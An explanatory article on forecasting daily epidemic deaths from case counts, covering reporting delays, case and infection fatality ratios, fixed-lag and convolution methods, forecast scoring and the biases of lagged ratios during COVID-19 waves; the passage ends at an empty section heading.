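# Forecasting daily epidemic deaths from case counts and fatality ratios: methods, errors and track record

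## Cases, deaths and the delay between them

Forecasters can predict deaths in the short term from case counts because many people who die of an infectious disease such as COVID-19 are first recorded as cases and die days or weeks later. The simplest forecast multiplies the current number of cases by the share of cases that end in death, and moves the result forward by the typical delay between recording a case and death. Most of the evidence on how well this works dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments published daily counts of cases and deaths and dozens of research groups published forecasts that anyone could later check.

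### The dates of one fatal infection

The table shows a timeline for a hypothetical woman of 70 who catches the virus on 1 November. It uses typical delays from *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) last updated in March 2021. The two days between test and case report are an assumption.

| Event | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | 1 November | |
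| First symptoms | 7 November | about 6 days after infection (mean) |
| Test | 9 November | 2 days after symptoms (median, all who test positive) |
| Case report | 11 November | 2 days after the test (assumed) |
| Death | 23 November | 16 days after symptoms (median, ages 65 and over) |
| Death report | 16 December | 23 days after death (median, ages 65 and over) |

She died 12 days after her case was reported, but her death was reported 35 days after her case. In the same age group, the middle half of deaths came between 9 and 25 days after symptoms began, and the middle half of death reports came between 4 and 59 days after the death. Some people also miss steps in this sequence. For example, a man who dies at home without a test never becomes a confirmed case, and his death may never be included in the COVID-19 count. *On Identifying and Mitigating Bias* (Angelopoulos, Pathak and colleagues,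 2020) represents the whole sequence as a chain in which each step has its own probability and time lag.

Official daily counts normally use the report dates. The World Health Organization (WHO) compiles cases and deaths "by date reported", according to Our World in Data's *Weekly confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (2025). Johns Hopkins University, whose figures most American forecasters used, collected each country's running total every morning and subtracted the previous day's. Our World in Data explains that this gives the number of deaths reported in the last 24 hours, whenever they happened. The count for 16 December would therefore include the death of the woman in the table, more than three weeks after she died. A forecast of reported deaths can differ from a forecast of deaths by day of death even when both are correct.

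Weekly deaths calculated by subtracting successive totals could be negative when a state removed deaths from its total after a change of rules. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found 11 such values in their American data and did not score them. Counting by symptom date avoids some of this trouble, but the latest days always look too low until the remaining reports arrive. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, recommend using symptom dates for cases and drop the most recent dates. The alternative is a nowcast, an estimate of what has already happened but has not yet been recorded.

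### Fatality ratios and ascertainment

A confirmed case is an infected person included in the official count after a test or diagnosis. The case fatality ratio (CFR) is the share of confirmed cases that end in death. The infection fatality ratio (IFR) is the share of all infections that end in death, including undetected ones. Ascertainment is the share of infections that become confirmed cases. Usage varies. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, use "CFR" for what most authors call the IFR.

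Suppose a disease infects 100,000 people in a region and kills 500 of them, an IFR of 0.5%. Testing finds 10,000 of the infections, including all 500 that will be fatal, so ascertainment is 10% and the CFR is 5%. The next wave causes the same number of infections and deaths as the first, but the region doubles its testing and finds 20,000 infections, so the CFR falls to 2.5%. A forecaster who still used the 5% ratio would predict 1,000 deaths, twice the true number.

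The general relation is:

CFR = IFR × (share of fatal infections that become confirmed cases) ÷ ascertainment

The CFR exceeds the IFR because severe cases are more likely than mild ones to be hospitalised, tested and recorded. Low ascertainment alone would not cause this difference. If the region had picked 10,000 infected people at random, about 50 of them would have died, and the CFR would have matched the IFR at 0.5%. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) lists influenza, Middle East respiratory syndrome and Ebola among the diseases for which analysts had suspected this bias towards severe cases.

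For COVID-19, the gap between CFR and IFR was large. WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) reported national CFR estimates from under 0.1% to over 25%. Antibody surveys, which detect past infections that testing missed, at the time put the IFR at roughly 0.5 to 1%. CDC's planning figure was 11 infections per reported case, with a range of 6 to 24 across the places surveyed in spring 2020. That corresponds to an ascertainment of about 9%, with a range of 4 to 17%.

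A forecaster who works from confirmed cases mostly doesn't need the IFR. Brouwer and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from case data alone what fraction of infections is being reported, but the CFR can usually be estimated because both cases and deaths are observed. That estimate depends on the fraction of infections being reported at the time, so it becomes outdated when testing changes.

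### Why the crude ratio is too low while an epidemic grows

The most obvious way to estimate the CFR is to divide deaths so far by cases so far. While an epidemic is growing, this estimate is too low because many of the cases are only days old and some of those patients will die later.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let a share *f* of cases die, and let each death enter the count *L* days after the case. Total deaths today then equal *f* times the total cases of *L* days ago. If total cases double every *d* days, the earlier total was smaller than today's by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), so:

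crude ratio = *f* ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

Lipsitch and colleagues use a delay of three weeks and a doubling time of two weeks, which makes the crude ratio too low by a factor of about 2.8. A true CFR of 5% would appear as 1.8%. Anyone who applied that figure to 1,000 new cases would expect 18 deaths, when 50 would eventually occur.

Real delays vary from patient to patient, which reduces the error somewhat because the quick deaths come from the recent, more numerous cases. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) gives the formula for exponentially distributed delays, where short delays are the most common but a few are very long. If the mean delay is *T* days and cases grow at a rate *r* per day, the crude ratio is 1/(1 + *rT*) of its final value. With the same three-week mean and two-week doubling time, the crude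 ratio is too low by a factor of about 2 instead of 2.8.

They tested the correction on the 2003 Hong Kong outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. Of 1,755 confirmed cases, 302 eventually died, or 17.2%, and the crude ratio had been lower than that during the growth phase. Using only data from 19 March to 2 April, the corrected estimate for 27 March was 18.1%. This was close to the final figure, but the 95% interval ran from 10.5% to 28.1%, so a planner at the time could not have known how accurate the estimate was.

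One attempted correction is to count only resolved cases, meaning people who have died or recovered. By 18 May 2020 the world had recorded about 317,000 deaths, 4.8 million cases and 1.8 million recoveries, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues. The crude ratio of deaths to cases was 6.6%, while dividing deaths by deaths plus recoveries gives 15%. WHO warns that this second method overestimates the ratio if patients die faster than they recover, or if deaths are more likely to be recorded than recoveries.

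Once cases start to fall, the bias in the ratio depends on which counts are used. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect an upward bias for some weeks after a measure such as social distancing, because new cases drop while earlier patients go on dying. This is true of the ratio of one day's deaths to the same day's cases. But if the CFR is constant, the ratio of cumulative deaths to cumulative cases should, apart from chance, only rise towards its final value, because every death counted belongs to a case already counted.

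### What a forecast a few weeks ahead is for

A forecast's horizon is how far it extends beyond the last available data. Many teams forecasting COVID-19 deaths in the United States kept to horizons of one to four weeks. Cramer and colleagues write that such forecasts can inform decisions about where to send protective equipment, medicines and vaccines, how many staff to call in, and whether to close schools. Death forecasts also give mortuaries time to find space and officials a figure to use when warning the public. They are a less direct guide to the need for hospital beds than forecasts of admissions, since many of the patients who will die in the next fortnight already occupy a bed.

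Case counts alone can be used to forecast deaths only roughly as far ahead as the delay between case and death. Many of the people who will die in that period have already been counted as cases, and the forecaster has to estimate how many will die and when. Further ahead, an increasing share of deaths will be among people who are not yet infected, so forecasting deaths also requires forecasting infections, which depend on behaviour, policy and new variants.

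*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* distinguishes forecasts, which describe "what will happen", from scenarios, which describe "what would happen if" certain assumptions held. Brouwer and colleagues took Michigan's data up to 5 April 2021 and projected the next four weeks under three scenarios, with transmission unchanged, 25% higher and 25% lower. If transmission in fact fell by half, none of the three was a failed prediction, because each applied only under its own assumption. CDC likewise warned that its planning values were not predictions. Their fatality ratios for people over 65 ranged from 2.6% to 27% of infections across the scenarios. A forecast has to allow for whatever might change, so it can fairly be tested against the later count.

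### How forecasts are judged

If a forecast gives 120 deaths for a week and the authorities report 100, the absolute error is 20 deaths and the relative error is 20%. The mean absolute error is the average of the absolute errors over many forecasts, and it gives most weight to large places and to peaks. Relative error puts large and small places on the same scale, but when counts are small, a miss of a few deaths can produce a very large percentage. A forecast of three deaths when one occurs is off by 200%. Relative error is also asymmetric, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount.

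Most epidemic forecasters now publish ranges as well as single numbers. Coverage is the share of later observations that fall inside the stated range. A 95% interval should contain the outcome about 95 times in 100, so a forecaster whose intervals had 60% coverage was far too confident. Forecasters can easily raise their coverage by widening their ranges, because a very wide range will contain almost any outcome.

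The weighted interval score (WIS) closes that loophole by charging for width. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for use with COVID-19 forecasts. It starts from a score for a single interval:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the observation falls outside

Here α is the probability that the forecast assigns to values outside the interval, so it is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% one. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an observation of 30. The width adds 20 to the score and the miss of 10 adds 40, for a total of 60. The same miss outside a 95% interval would add 400, because the forecaster was much more confident that the observation would fall inside it.

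The WIS combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the median, the forecast's middle value:

WIS = [½ × |observation − median| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] ÷ (number of intervals + ½)

A lower WIS is better, and the score is measured in deaths. If the forecast in the example has a median of 50 and only one interval, its WIS is (10 + 15) ÷ 1.5, or about 17. A forecast with the same median and a wider range, from 25 to 75, would have scored 15. If the observation had been 50, the narrower forecast would have scored 3.3 and the wider one 8.3. For a single-number forecast, the WIS equals the absolute error, so evaluators can compare forecasts with and without ranges.

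Any such score reflects a judgement about which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the hospital beds needed, one centred near 60 and the other near 80, when the actual need was 190. The higher forecast gets a better WIS because it was closer. The logarithmic score, an older measure, depends only on the probability a forecast assigned to the exact outcome. The lower forecast does better on it because its probability was spread more widely. The higher forecast was arguably more useful to a hospital, though both were far too low.

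A forecast's score is hard to interpret alone, so it is usually compared with the score of a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast that a serious method should beat. In the American evaluation, the baseline used last week's deaths as the median for every coming week and set its range from past week-to-week changes. A model's relative weighted interval score (WIS) is its WIS divided by the baseline's, adjusted for how difficult the model's set of forecasts was. A value of 0.8 means a fifth less error than the baseline, and a value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

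How good a model looks depends on what it is compared with. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) measured influenza forecasts against an existing combination of many models instead of a no-change rule. On that scale, the no-change baseline scored between 1.36 and 1.78 for national hospital admissions over three seasons, so a model that scored 1.2 would be worse than the combination but still well ahead of no change.

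## How a death forecast is computed from case counts

Forecasting deaths from recent case counts requires a case fatality ratio (CFR) and an estimate of the time between the report of a case and the report of a death. The two main methods differ in how they treat that time. A fixed-lag forecast uses a single number of days, the lag, while a convolution forecast uses a delay distribution, which gives the probability of each possible delay in days for a fatal case.

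### The fixed-lag forecast

Daily counts usually dip at weekends and jump when an authority clears a backlog, so the first step is to smooth them. Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, replaces each day's count with the average of that day and the six before it. *Estimating how disease severity varies over the course of an outbreak*, a guide to the software package cfr, uses a seven-day median instead, which a single extreme day barely affects. Smoothing cases and deaths the same way leaves the lag between them unchanged. With a seven-day average, the forecast is for average daily deaths over the week ending on the target date.

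The forecaster then picks a lag of *L* days and estimates the CFR by the lagged ratio:

lagged ratio = deaths today ÷ cases *L* days ago

Multiplying today's cases by this ratio gives the forecast:

deaths *L* days from now = lagged ratio × cases today

Suppose a region now reports 40 deaths and 3,000 cases a day, and reported 2,000 cases a day two weeks ago. With a 14-day lag, the fatality ratio is 40 divided by 2,000, or 2%, and the forecast for two weeks from now is 2% of 3,000, or 60 deaths a day. To forecast deaths five days from now, the forecaster would apply the ratio to the cases reported nine days ago.

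Combining the two formulas gives a forecast equal to today's deaths times the factor by which cases grew over the last *L* days. Cases in the region rose by half in two weeks, so the method predicts that deaths will rise by half in the next two. If testing finds a constant fraction of infections, that fraction cancels out and the forecaster doesn't need to know it, but any change in it during the last *L* days carries over into the forecast.

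### Choosing the lag

Most analysts choose the lag between cases and deaths by correlation. They pair each day's deaths with the cases from 0, 1, 2 or more days earlier, calculate the correlation for each lag, and keep the lag with the highest. *Analysis of temporal trends in potential COVID-19 cases reported through NHS Pathways* applies this method to hospital deaths in England and reports of possible COVID-19 made by phone or online, testing lags from 0 to 30 days. It leaves out the last three weeks because their death counts were still incomplete. *Case fatality rate considering the lag time from the onset of COVID-19* uses weekly counts for Japan, so it can only find a lag in whole weeks. Analysts can also take the lag from earlier research. *Using Random Effect Models to Produce Robust Estimates of Death Rates* draws on 13 sources and settles on about 14 days from first symptoms to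 death, which is not the same interval as that between the report of a case and the report of a death.

*Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis* (Thomas and Marks, 2021) estimates the CFR and the lag between cases and deaths together. For every lag from 0 to 25 days, the method fits a straight line to total deaths against total cases that many days earlier. It keeps the lag with the smallest error, and the slope of that line is the estimated CFR. For Italy's first wave, the lag was 4 days and the CFR was 14.4%. The method already gave this CFR on 26 March 2020, when the crude ratio of deaths to cases was 10.3%. The crude ratio reached 14.5% by the end of June. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, the lag was 22 days. The method's estimates from 17 April onwards were between 12% and 17%, while the crude ratio rose from 5.3% on that date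 to about 17% at the end of the outbreak.

Four days is far shorter than the 12 to 22 days that other researchers had estimated between first symptoms and death. Thomas and Marks suggest that Italy was testing mainly people who were already ill enough for hospital, and that results then took time to arrive. Spain provides good evidence for this kind of explanation. Its original data gave a lag of one day and a CFR of 10%. In August 2020 the authorities moved the dates of reported cases nearly two weeks earlier but barely changed the deaths. The same method then gave a lag of 14 days and a CFR of 11%. Late testing should also raise the CFR, since it misses mild cases. Farooq, Sjödin and colleagues found in *Improving case fatality ratio estimates in ongoing pandemics through case-to-death time distribution* (2025) that European Union countries with a CFR above 10% generally had average delays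 of under seven days.

The method itself may partly explain why the fitted lags are short. When delays vary and a few are very long, most deaths come sooner than the average delay, so the death curve peaks early and then trails off. Farooq and colleagues found in simulations that a single-lag fit lines up the peaks of the case and death curves and therefore gives a lag shorter than the true average. The fitted CFR was also too low at the end of the outbreak.

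While cases grow exponentially, the lag can't be estimated from the counts. Shifting an exponential curve in time has the same effect as rescaling it, so every lag fits equally well, each with its own CFR. This affects CFR estimates more than death forecasts. Thomas and Marks forecast about three weeks of deaths in France from cases up to 16 October 2020, using a lag of 20 days and a CFR of 0.8%. When they fixed the lag at 15 or 25 days, the CFR came out at 0.7% or 1.0%, but the forecast barely changed.

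### The convolution forecast

The convolution forecast allows for patients who die sooner or later than the typical delay. The chance that a person reported as a case *k* days ago dies today is the CFR times the probability that a fatal case has a delay of *k* days. Adding up these chances over all earlier cases gives the expected number of deaths:

expected deaths on day *t* = sum over *k* of [cases on day *t*−*k* × π(*k*) × CFR]

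Here π(*k*) is the probability of a *k*-day delay, and the probabilities add up to 1. This kind of sum is called a convolution. Goldwasser lets the CFR change over time and gives each group of cases the CFR of the day it was reported. If every fatal case has the same delay of *L* days, the formula reduces to the fixed-lag forecast, CFR × cases on day *t*−*L*.

Dividing observed deaths by the same weighted sum of cases gives an estimate of the CFR:

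convolutional ratio = deaths today ÷ sum over *k* of [cases *k* days ago × π(*k*)]

The denominator of the convolutional ratio is the number of deaths that would be expected today if every case were fatal. If the delay from case to death is the same for every fatal case, this ratio equals the lagged ratio. Both can be misleading when the case fatality ratio (CFR) is changing.

The convolutional ratio derives from the method in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, which estimates one constant CFR from the total deaths and total weighted cases over the whole epidemic. This is equivalent to dividing the crude ratio by the share of cases whose outcome should already be known. When cases grow at a steady rate *r*, that share is the average of e^(−*rk*) over the distribution of delays *k*. The earlier formulas for a fixed delay and for exponentially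 distributed delays are special cases of this one.

### An example with steady growth

Suppose cases grow as e^(0.05*t*), or about 5% a day, and stood at 1,000 twenty days ago. There were 607 cases thirty days ago, 1,649 ten days ago and 2,718 today. The CFR is 2%. A quarter of fatal cases end in death after 10 days, half after 20 and a quarter after 30. Deaths today are:

0.02 × (¼ × 1,649 + ½ × 1,000 + ¼ × 607) = 21.3

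The convolutional ratio divides the 21.3 deaths by the weighted cases, 1,064, and recovers the true CFR of 2%. The lagged ratio with a 20-day lag divides the same deaths by 1,000 cases and gives 2.13%. This is slightly too high because cases ten days ago were 649 above the 20-day figure, while cases thirty days ago were only 393 below it.

For 20 days ahead, the fixed-lag forecast is 2.13% of 2,718, or 57.8 deaths. The convolution forecast is the same if growth continues, which would bring 4,482 cases ten days from now:

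0.02 × (¼ × 4,482 + ½ × 2,718 + ¼ × 1,649) = 57.8

A forecaster who combined the true CFR of 2% with a single 20-day lag would predict only 54.4 deaths. The lagged ratio is a worse estimate of the CFR but gives a better forecast here, because its error offsets the error from ignoring the spread of delays. The two errors offset each other only while the growth rate stays the same.

Of the 57.8 deaths, 35.4 come from cases already reported. The other 22.4 are among people who will be reported as cases ten days from now and die ten days after that. The share from future cases rises quickly with the horizon:

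| Days ahead | Expected deaths | From cases already reported | From cases still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 57.8 | 35.4 | 22.4 |
| 30 | 95.4 | 13.6 | 81.8 |

A death forecast therefore also needs a case forecast when it looks further ahead than the shortest delay from case report to death. If cases remained at 2,718 a day, future cases would add 13.6 deaths on day 20 instead of 22.4, for a total of 49.0. The fixed-lag forecast would still be 57.8, because it implicitly assumes continued growth. In real data, a few deaths occur within a day or two of the case report, so almost every forecast depends partly on future cases. A forecaster can extend the recent growth rate, as in this example, or put projected cases from a separate transmission model into the convolution.

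### Where the delay distribution comes from

The best source for the delay between diagnosis and death is a set of patient records that give both dates. Analysts usually fit a gamma, Weibull or lognormal distribution to the recorded delays, all of which can allow for a few very long ones. Records normally give dates but not times, so *Time between Symptom Onset, Hospitalisation and Recovery or Death*, a study of Belgian patients, treats a recorded delay of five days as anything from 4.5 to 5.5 days.

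*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* names three problems that researchers have rarely handled correctly:

- Censoring: the analyst knows only the interval in which an event happened, such as a day or a week.
- Right truncation: patients who will die later are missing from the records, so long delays are under-represented.
- Dynamical bias: in a growing epidemic, recent cases outnumber older ones, so the deaths on any one day include too many short delays.

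Early estimates of the time from symptoms to death can be very uncertain, even after a correction for epidemic growth. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* used 24 deaths from mainland China to estimate an average of 18.8 days, with a 95% interval of 15.7 to 49.7 days.

With fewer deaths than that, analysts may have to borrow delays from an earlier epidemic. For the 2009 swine flu pandemic, *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* analysed 399 American cases with two deaths and 2,978 Canadian cases with four. Using an average delay of nine days from historical influenza data, it raised the American CFR from 0.50% to 1.23% and the Canadian one from 0.13% to 0.18%. With averages from 6 to 14 days and different amounts of spread around them, the American estimate ranged from 0.81% to 4.48%, but the Canadian one only from 0.16% to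 0.22%. A larger share of the American cases were recent, so the American estimate depended heavily on how many of those patients had yet to die.

A forecaster can also combine sources. Goldwasser models the time from hospital admission to reported death in the United States with a gamma distribution. Its mean is 20 days, the lag with roughly the highest correlation, and its standard deviation of 18 days is based on British patient data.

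Thomas and Marks object to using delays from case studies because they can be much longer than the delay between official case and death reports, as in Italy. The cfr guide also warns that applying one delay distribution to every country probably introduces bias. These are good reasons to be careful with borrowed delays, but not to reject convolution, which works just as well with a distribution of the time from case report to death report.

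### Fitting the delay and the CFR together

Farooq and colleagues estimate the delay distribution from the same daily counts as the CFR, rather than borrowing it. In their distributed-delay method, the analyst chooses a lognormal or gamma curve, and the method estimates its mean and standard deviation. For any trial values of the mean, standard deviation and CFR, a convolution gives the deaths expected on each day so far. A computer search then looks for the values that minimise the sum of squared differences from reported deaths. It starts with a coarse grid of 1,000 combinations and continues with 5,000 trial solutions that move towards the best ones found so far. The method fits daily deaths rather than running totals because two S-shaped curves of totals can match closely even when the delay and CFR are wrong.

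They tested the method on deaths simulated from South Korea's spring 2020 case counts, using a CFR of 10% and an average delay of 8.6 days. From day 56, the estimate stayed within 5% of the true CFR. Dividing total deaths by the total cases of 14 days earlier reached that accuracy on day 66, and the crude ratio reached it on day 86. Across a range of simulations, the new method reached it 7 to 45 days before the crude ratio. The 14-day method was faster than the new method in three of them, including one in which the true average delay was 14 days.

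With real data from 34 countries, the distributed-delay estimates made 30 days after the first death were closer to the day-100 estimates than the simpler methods' estimates were. This suggests stability more than accuracy, because the true CFRs were unknown. The method assumes a constant CFR and gives a single best estimate without an interval.

Steady growth also makes it hard to separate the CFR from the delay. In the example above, a CFR of 1.29% with every death after 10 days would produce exactly the same daily deaths as the true values, and so would a CFR of 3.51% with every death after 30 days. Farooq and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, though they report reasonable estimates in their simulations.

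### Letting the CFR change

A forecast depends on the CFR of the most recent cases, but few of the deaths among them have happened yet. One approach is to estimate a separate CFR for every day. *Estimation of standardized real-time fatality rate for ongoing epidemics* (Qu and Lee, 2024) builds on an estimator that does this by minimising the squared error in daily deaths plus a penalty for each day-to-day change in the CFR. Without the penalty, the estimates could swing wildly to match every random rise and fall in deaths. The penalised CFR tends to stay level for a while and then step up or down.

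Qu and Lee apply this to each age group separately and average the results with fixed weights. In one of their simulations, old people's share of cases jumps from 20% to 60%, which raises the overall CFR even though no age group has become more likely to die. Their standardised rate removes that effect, which helps show whether the disease has become more dangerous. But a forecast of total deaths has to include the effect, so a forecaster would multiply each age group's CFR by its actual number of cases.

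Goldwasser, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution*, also let the CFR follow slopes and curves. They smooth the latest days more heavily, because today's CFR has so far affected only one day's deaths. They choose the amount of extra smoothing that would have best predicted the next day's deaths over the past 28 days.

They tested the method on real hospital admissions and simulated deaths for the United States and each of its 50 states, so they knew the true share of admissions that ended in death. The new method's real-time estimates were off by just under 2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the convolutional ratio and 2.7 for the lagged ratio. All three methods used the true average delay, but the new one kept its advantage when the assumed average was up to five days off. These errors are in the ratio,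 and a more accurate ratio may not improve the death forecast by as much, as the steady-growth example illustrates.

### From expected deaths to a forecast interval

Even a forecaster who knew the CFR, the delays and all future cases could not predict the exact number of deaths. If 1,000 people each have a 2% chance of dying, the number of deaths follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The deaths on one day come from cases of many days, each with its own small chance of a death that day. This makes the exact distribution hard to calculate, but the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, is very close to it. In the American data of Goldwasser and colleagues, the Poisson variance was about 1.3% too large. For the forecast of 57.8 deaths, a Poisson distribution gives a 95% interval of about 43 to 73.

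Reported deaths usually vary more than this because of backlogs and irregular reporting. Forecasters often use a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter φ:

variance = mean + mean² ÷ φ

A smaller φ means more variation. With φ = 10, the interval for 57.8 deaths widens to roughly 25 to 100. *Model definition*, the documentation for a function in the forecasting package EpiNow2, describes a model that combines this distribution with a weight for each day of the week. The seven weights add up to 7, so they move reports between days without changing the weekly total if the expected count is the same every day. If Sunday's weight is 0.6, an expected 57.8 deaths becomes 34.7.

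The CFR is uncertain as well. The cfr guide treats deaths as a binomial sample from the delay-weighted cases. In the steady-growth example, that means 21 deaths out of 1,064, which gives a 95% interval for the CFR of about 1.2% to 3.0%. Expected deaths 20 days ahead could then range from 35 to 87, before allowing for chance variation in that day's deaths. Using a whole week of data, with 129 deaths, narrows the CFR interval to between 1.7% and 2.4% and the range of expected deaths to between 48 and 69. Chance variation partly averages out in a weekly total, but an error in the CFR shifts every day in the same direction. The guide also warns that treating the delay distribution as known will probably make the CFR interval too narrow.

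Forecasters can combine these uncertainties by simulation. They draw a CFR, a delay distribution and a future course of cases at random from their plausible ranges, calculate expected deaths by convolution, and then draw a death count from a negative binomial distribution with that mean. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the counts as the forecast interval. The interval reflects only the uncertainty included in the simulation, so it can be narrow and still far from the actual death count if a change in testing has made the CFR outdated.

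## What mathematics and simulation show about errors in the ratio

The lagged and convolutional ratios can be wrong even when the authorities count every case and death correctly. Goldwasser and four co-authors derived formulas for the bias of both ratios, which is the expected estimate minus the true fatality ratio of today's cases. The formulas leave out the random scatter in daily deaths. They apply to both deaths per case and deaths per hospital admission.

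### When the fatality ratio changes

Even a forecaster who knows the delay distribution exactly will get a biased convolutional ratio if the CFR has changed recently. The bias is:

bias = sum over *k* of [*w*(*k*) × (CFR *k* days ago − CFR today)]

*w*(*k*) = cases *k* days ago × π(*k*) ÷ sum over *j* of [cases *j* days ago × π(*j*)]

The weights *w*(*k*) add up to 1, so the convolutional ratio is a weighted average of past CFRs. It is too high when the CFR has been falling and too low when the CFR has been rising. Apart from random variation, it stays between the lowest and highest CFRs of the period it covers.

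The size of the bias also depends on the delay to death and on whether cases are rising or falling. Suppose the CFR has fallen steadily from 2.6% thirty days ago to 2% today, and fatal cases end in death after 10, 20 or 30 days with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, as in the earlier example. If cases have been level, the convolutional ratio is 2.4%, which was the true CFR 20 days ago, so the bias is 0.4 percentage points. If the delays were twice as long and the CFR had fallen at the same rate throughout, the bias would be 0.8 points. With the original delays, the bias is 0.35 points if cases have been growing by about 5% a day. It is 0.45 points if they have been shrinking at that rate, because the older cases, which had the higher CFR, then outnumber the recent ones.

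Goldwasser simulated deaths from real US hospital admissions, using a fatality ratio that rose and fell in a regular wave. The convolutional ratio followed this wave some days late, with peaks and troughs about one percentage point less extreme. On real data, both ratios were slow to show the rise in deaths per admission when the Delta variant spread in the United States in summer 2021. The bias was generally smaller in New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois, where the best-fitting lag was 17 days or less, than in California, Texas and Florida, where the lag was longer.

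### When the assumed delay is wrong

In practice the forecaster has to assume a delay distribution, and the lagged ratio assumes a very unrealistic one, with every death on the same day after the case report. The effect depends on a single factor, *A*:

*A* = sum over *k* of [cases *k* days ago × true π(*k*)] ÷ sum over *k* of [cases *k* days ago × assumed π(*k*)]

bias = *A* × (bias with the true delays) + CFR today × (*A* − 1)

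The expected estimate is *A* times what it would have been with the true delays. For the lagged ratio, the denominator of the fraction is the number of cases one lag ago. In the steady-growth example, *A* is 1,064 ÷ 1,000, or 1.064, so the lagged ratio came out at 2.13% instead of 2%.

A wrong lag distorts the fatality ratio much more when cases are growing fast. Romer, in *The Growth-Severity Confound*, compares an Omicron wave growing by 20% a day with an earlier wave growing by 10% a day. If deaths come 20 days after cases, dividing each day's deaths by the same day's cases gives a ratio that is too low by a factor of 38 for Omicron and 6.7 for the earlier wave. Omicron then looks almost six times milder even if the two are equally deadly. Romer puts the possible bias closer to a factor of 10 than a factor of 2.

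A lag equal to the average delay avoids errors of that size, but *A* still moves away from 1 whenever cases rise or fall sharply. During a steep rise, the lagged ratio is usually too high because some of the many recent patients die sooner than average, adding to the deaths from the lag day. One lag after the peak, the ratio drops sharply because it divides deaths by the wave's highest case count, although most of those deaths come from days with fewer cases. The ratio jumps once cases level out at a low number, because some patients from the peak are still dying when the lag day already has few cases.

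All of this happened in a simulation that Goldwasser based on American hospital admissions in the Omicron wave, with a lag of 16 days:

| Stage of the wave | *A* | Lagged ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep rise, early January 2022 | 1.25 | 20% | 15% |
| Fall, early February 2022 | just under 0.8 | 12.5% | about 15% |
| Levelling out, start of April 2022 | 1.68 | 25% | just under 14% |

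In April, the lagged ratio made it look as if the disease had become far more dangerous, when it had become slightly less dangerous. A convolutional ratio with delays that were too short on average was also too high, but by less, and reached 18%. One with delays that were too long was too low in April, by a smaller amount.

### A constant ratio and the Omicron wave

In another simulation, Goldwasser kept the true share of admissions ending in death at 10%. He again used real admissions and calculated deaths from them with the convolution formula, without adding noise. The lagged ratio reached 13% when the average delay was 12 days and 15% when it was 24 days. The convolutional ratio, which was given the true delays, stayed at 10%.

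The true ratio is unknown in real data, so the comparison needs an outside benchmark. The National Hospital Care Survey recorded deaths among COVID-19 patients at 601 American hospitals. It did not count deaths outside hospitals, so Goldwasser divided its figures by the share of COVID-19 deaths that occurred in hospitals, which was about 60% in 2022 and nearly 70% before that. The resulting benchmark stayed at around 15% until April 2022 and then fell to 9% within two months. During that decline, the lagged ratio rose to nearly 30%.

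The benchmark is approximate, and Goldwasser suspects that it is too high for late 2022, but such an error could not explain a gap of 20 percentage points in the spring. Two other benchmarks followed broadly the same trend at somewhat different levels. The false surge also appeared with every lag from two to five weeks, and using final counts instead of those available at the time made little difference. Counting deaths by the day they occurred reduced the bias substantially by removing the reporting delay, but those counts did not exist in real time.

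The convolutional ratio also surged that spring. Goldwasser attributes most of its error to the method, because every delay distribution in the sensitivity tests gave a similar surge. This explanation seems incomplete. With the right delays, the convolutional ratio is an average of past true ratios, which had been no higher than about 15% since January according to the benchmark. A falling ratio can make the estimate too high, but not higher than the highest recent true ratio.

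Longer delays probably contributed. The lag that best matched admissions to reported deaths was a few days during Delta but more than 30 days during Omicron, while the delay distributions in those tests stayed fixed. In a separate simulation with changing delays, Goldwasser calculated both ratios using an average delay of 18 days throughout. Both were again much too high in April 2022, and the lagged ratio passed 30% as the true ratio fell towards 10%. The error was even larger in the Delta wave, when 18 days was too long. The lagged ratio peaked at 60%, three times the true value.

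### The same test with cases

Most of these tests concern deaths per hospital admission, not deaths per case. Goldwasser chose admissions because American hospitals had to report them every day and dated them by the day of admission. Case counts used the report date, which was sometimes up to 45 days after infection, and the share of infections they captured kept changing. There was also no good outside benchmark for the CFR.

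Simulating deaths from real case counts gave the same patterns but larger errors. The lagged ratio reached 2.5% when the true CFR was 1%. The factor *A* peaked at around 2.5, compared with about 1.5 for admissions, because cases had risen and fallen more steeply proportionally. With the true delays, the convolutional ratio again stayed fairly close to the true CFR.

This is the more relevant result for forecasts based on cases, but the simulation did not separately model changes in testing, which can move the CFR quickly without any change in the disease. Its true CFR curve had the shape of the hospital benchmark, scaled down to the average CFR for 2020 to 2022. In real case data, changes in testing would add to the bias that comes from a changing CFR.

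### From a wrong ratio to a wrong forecast

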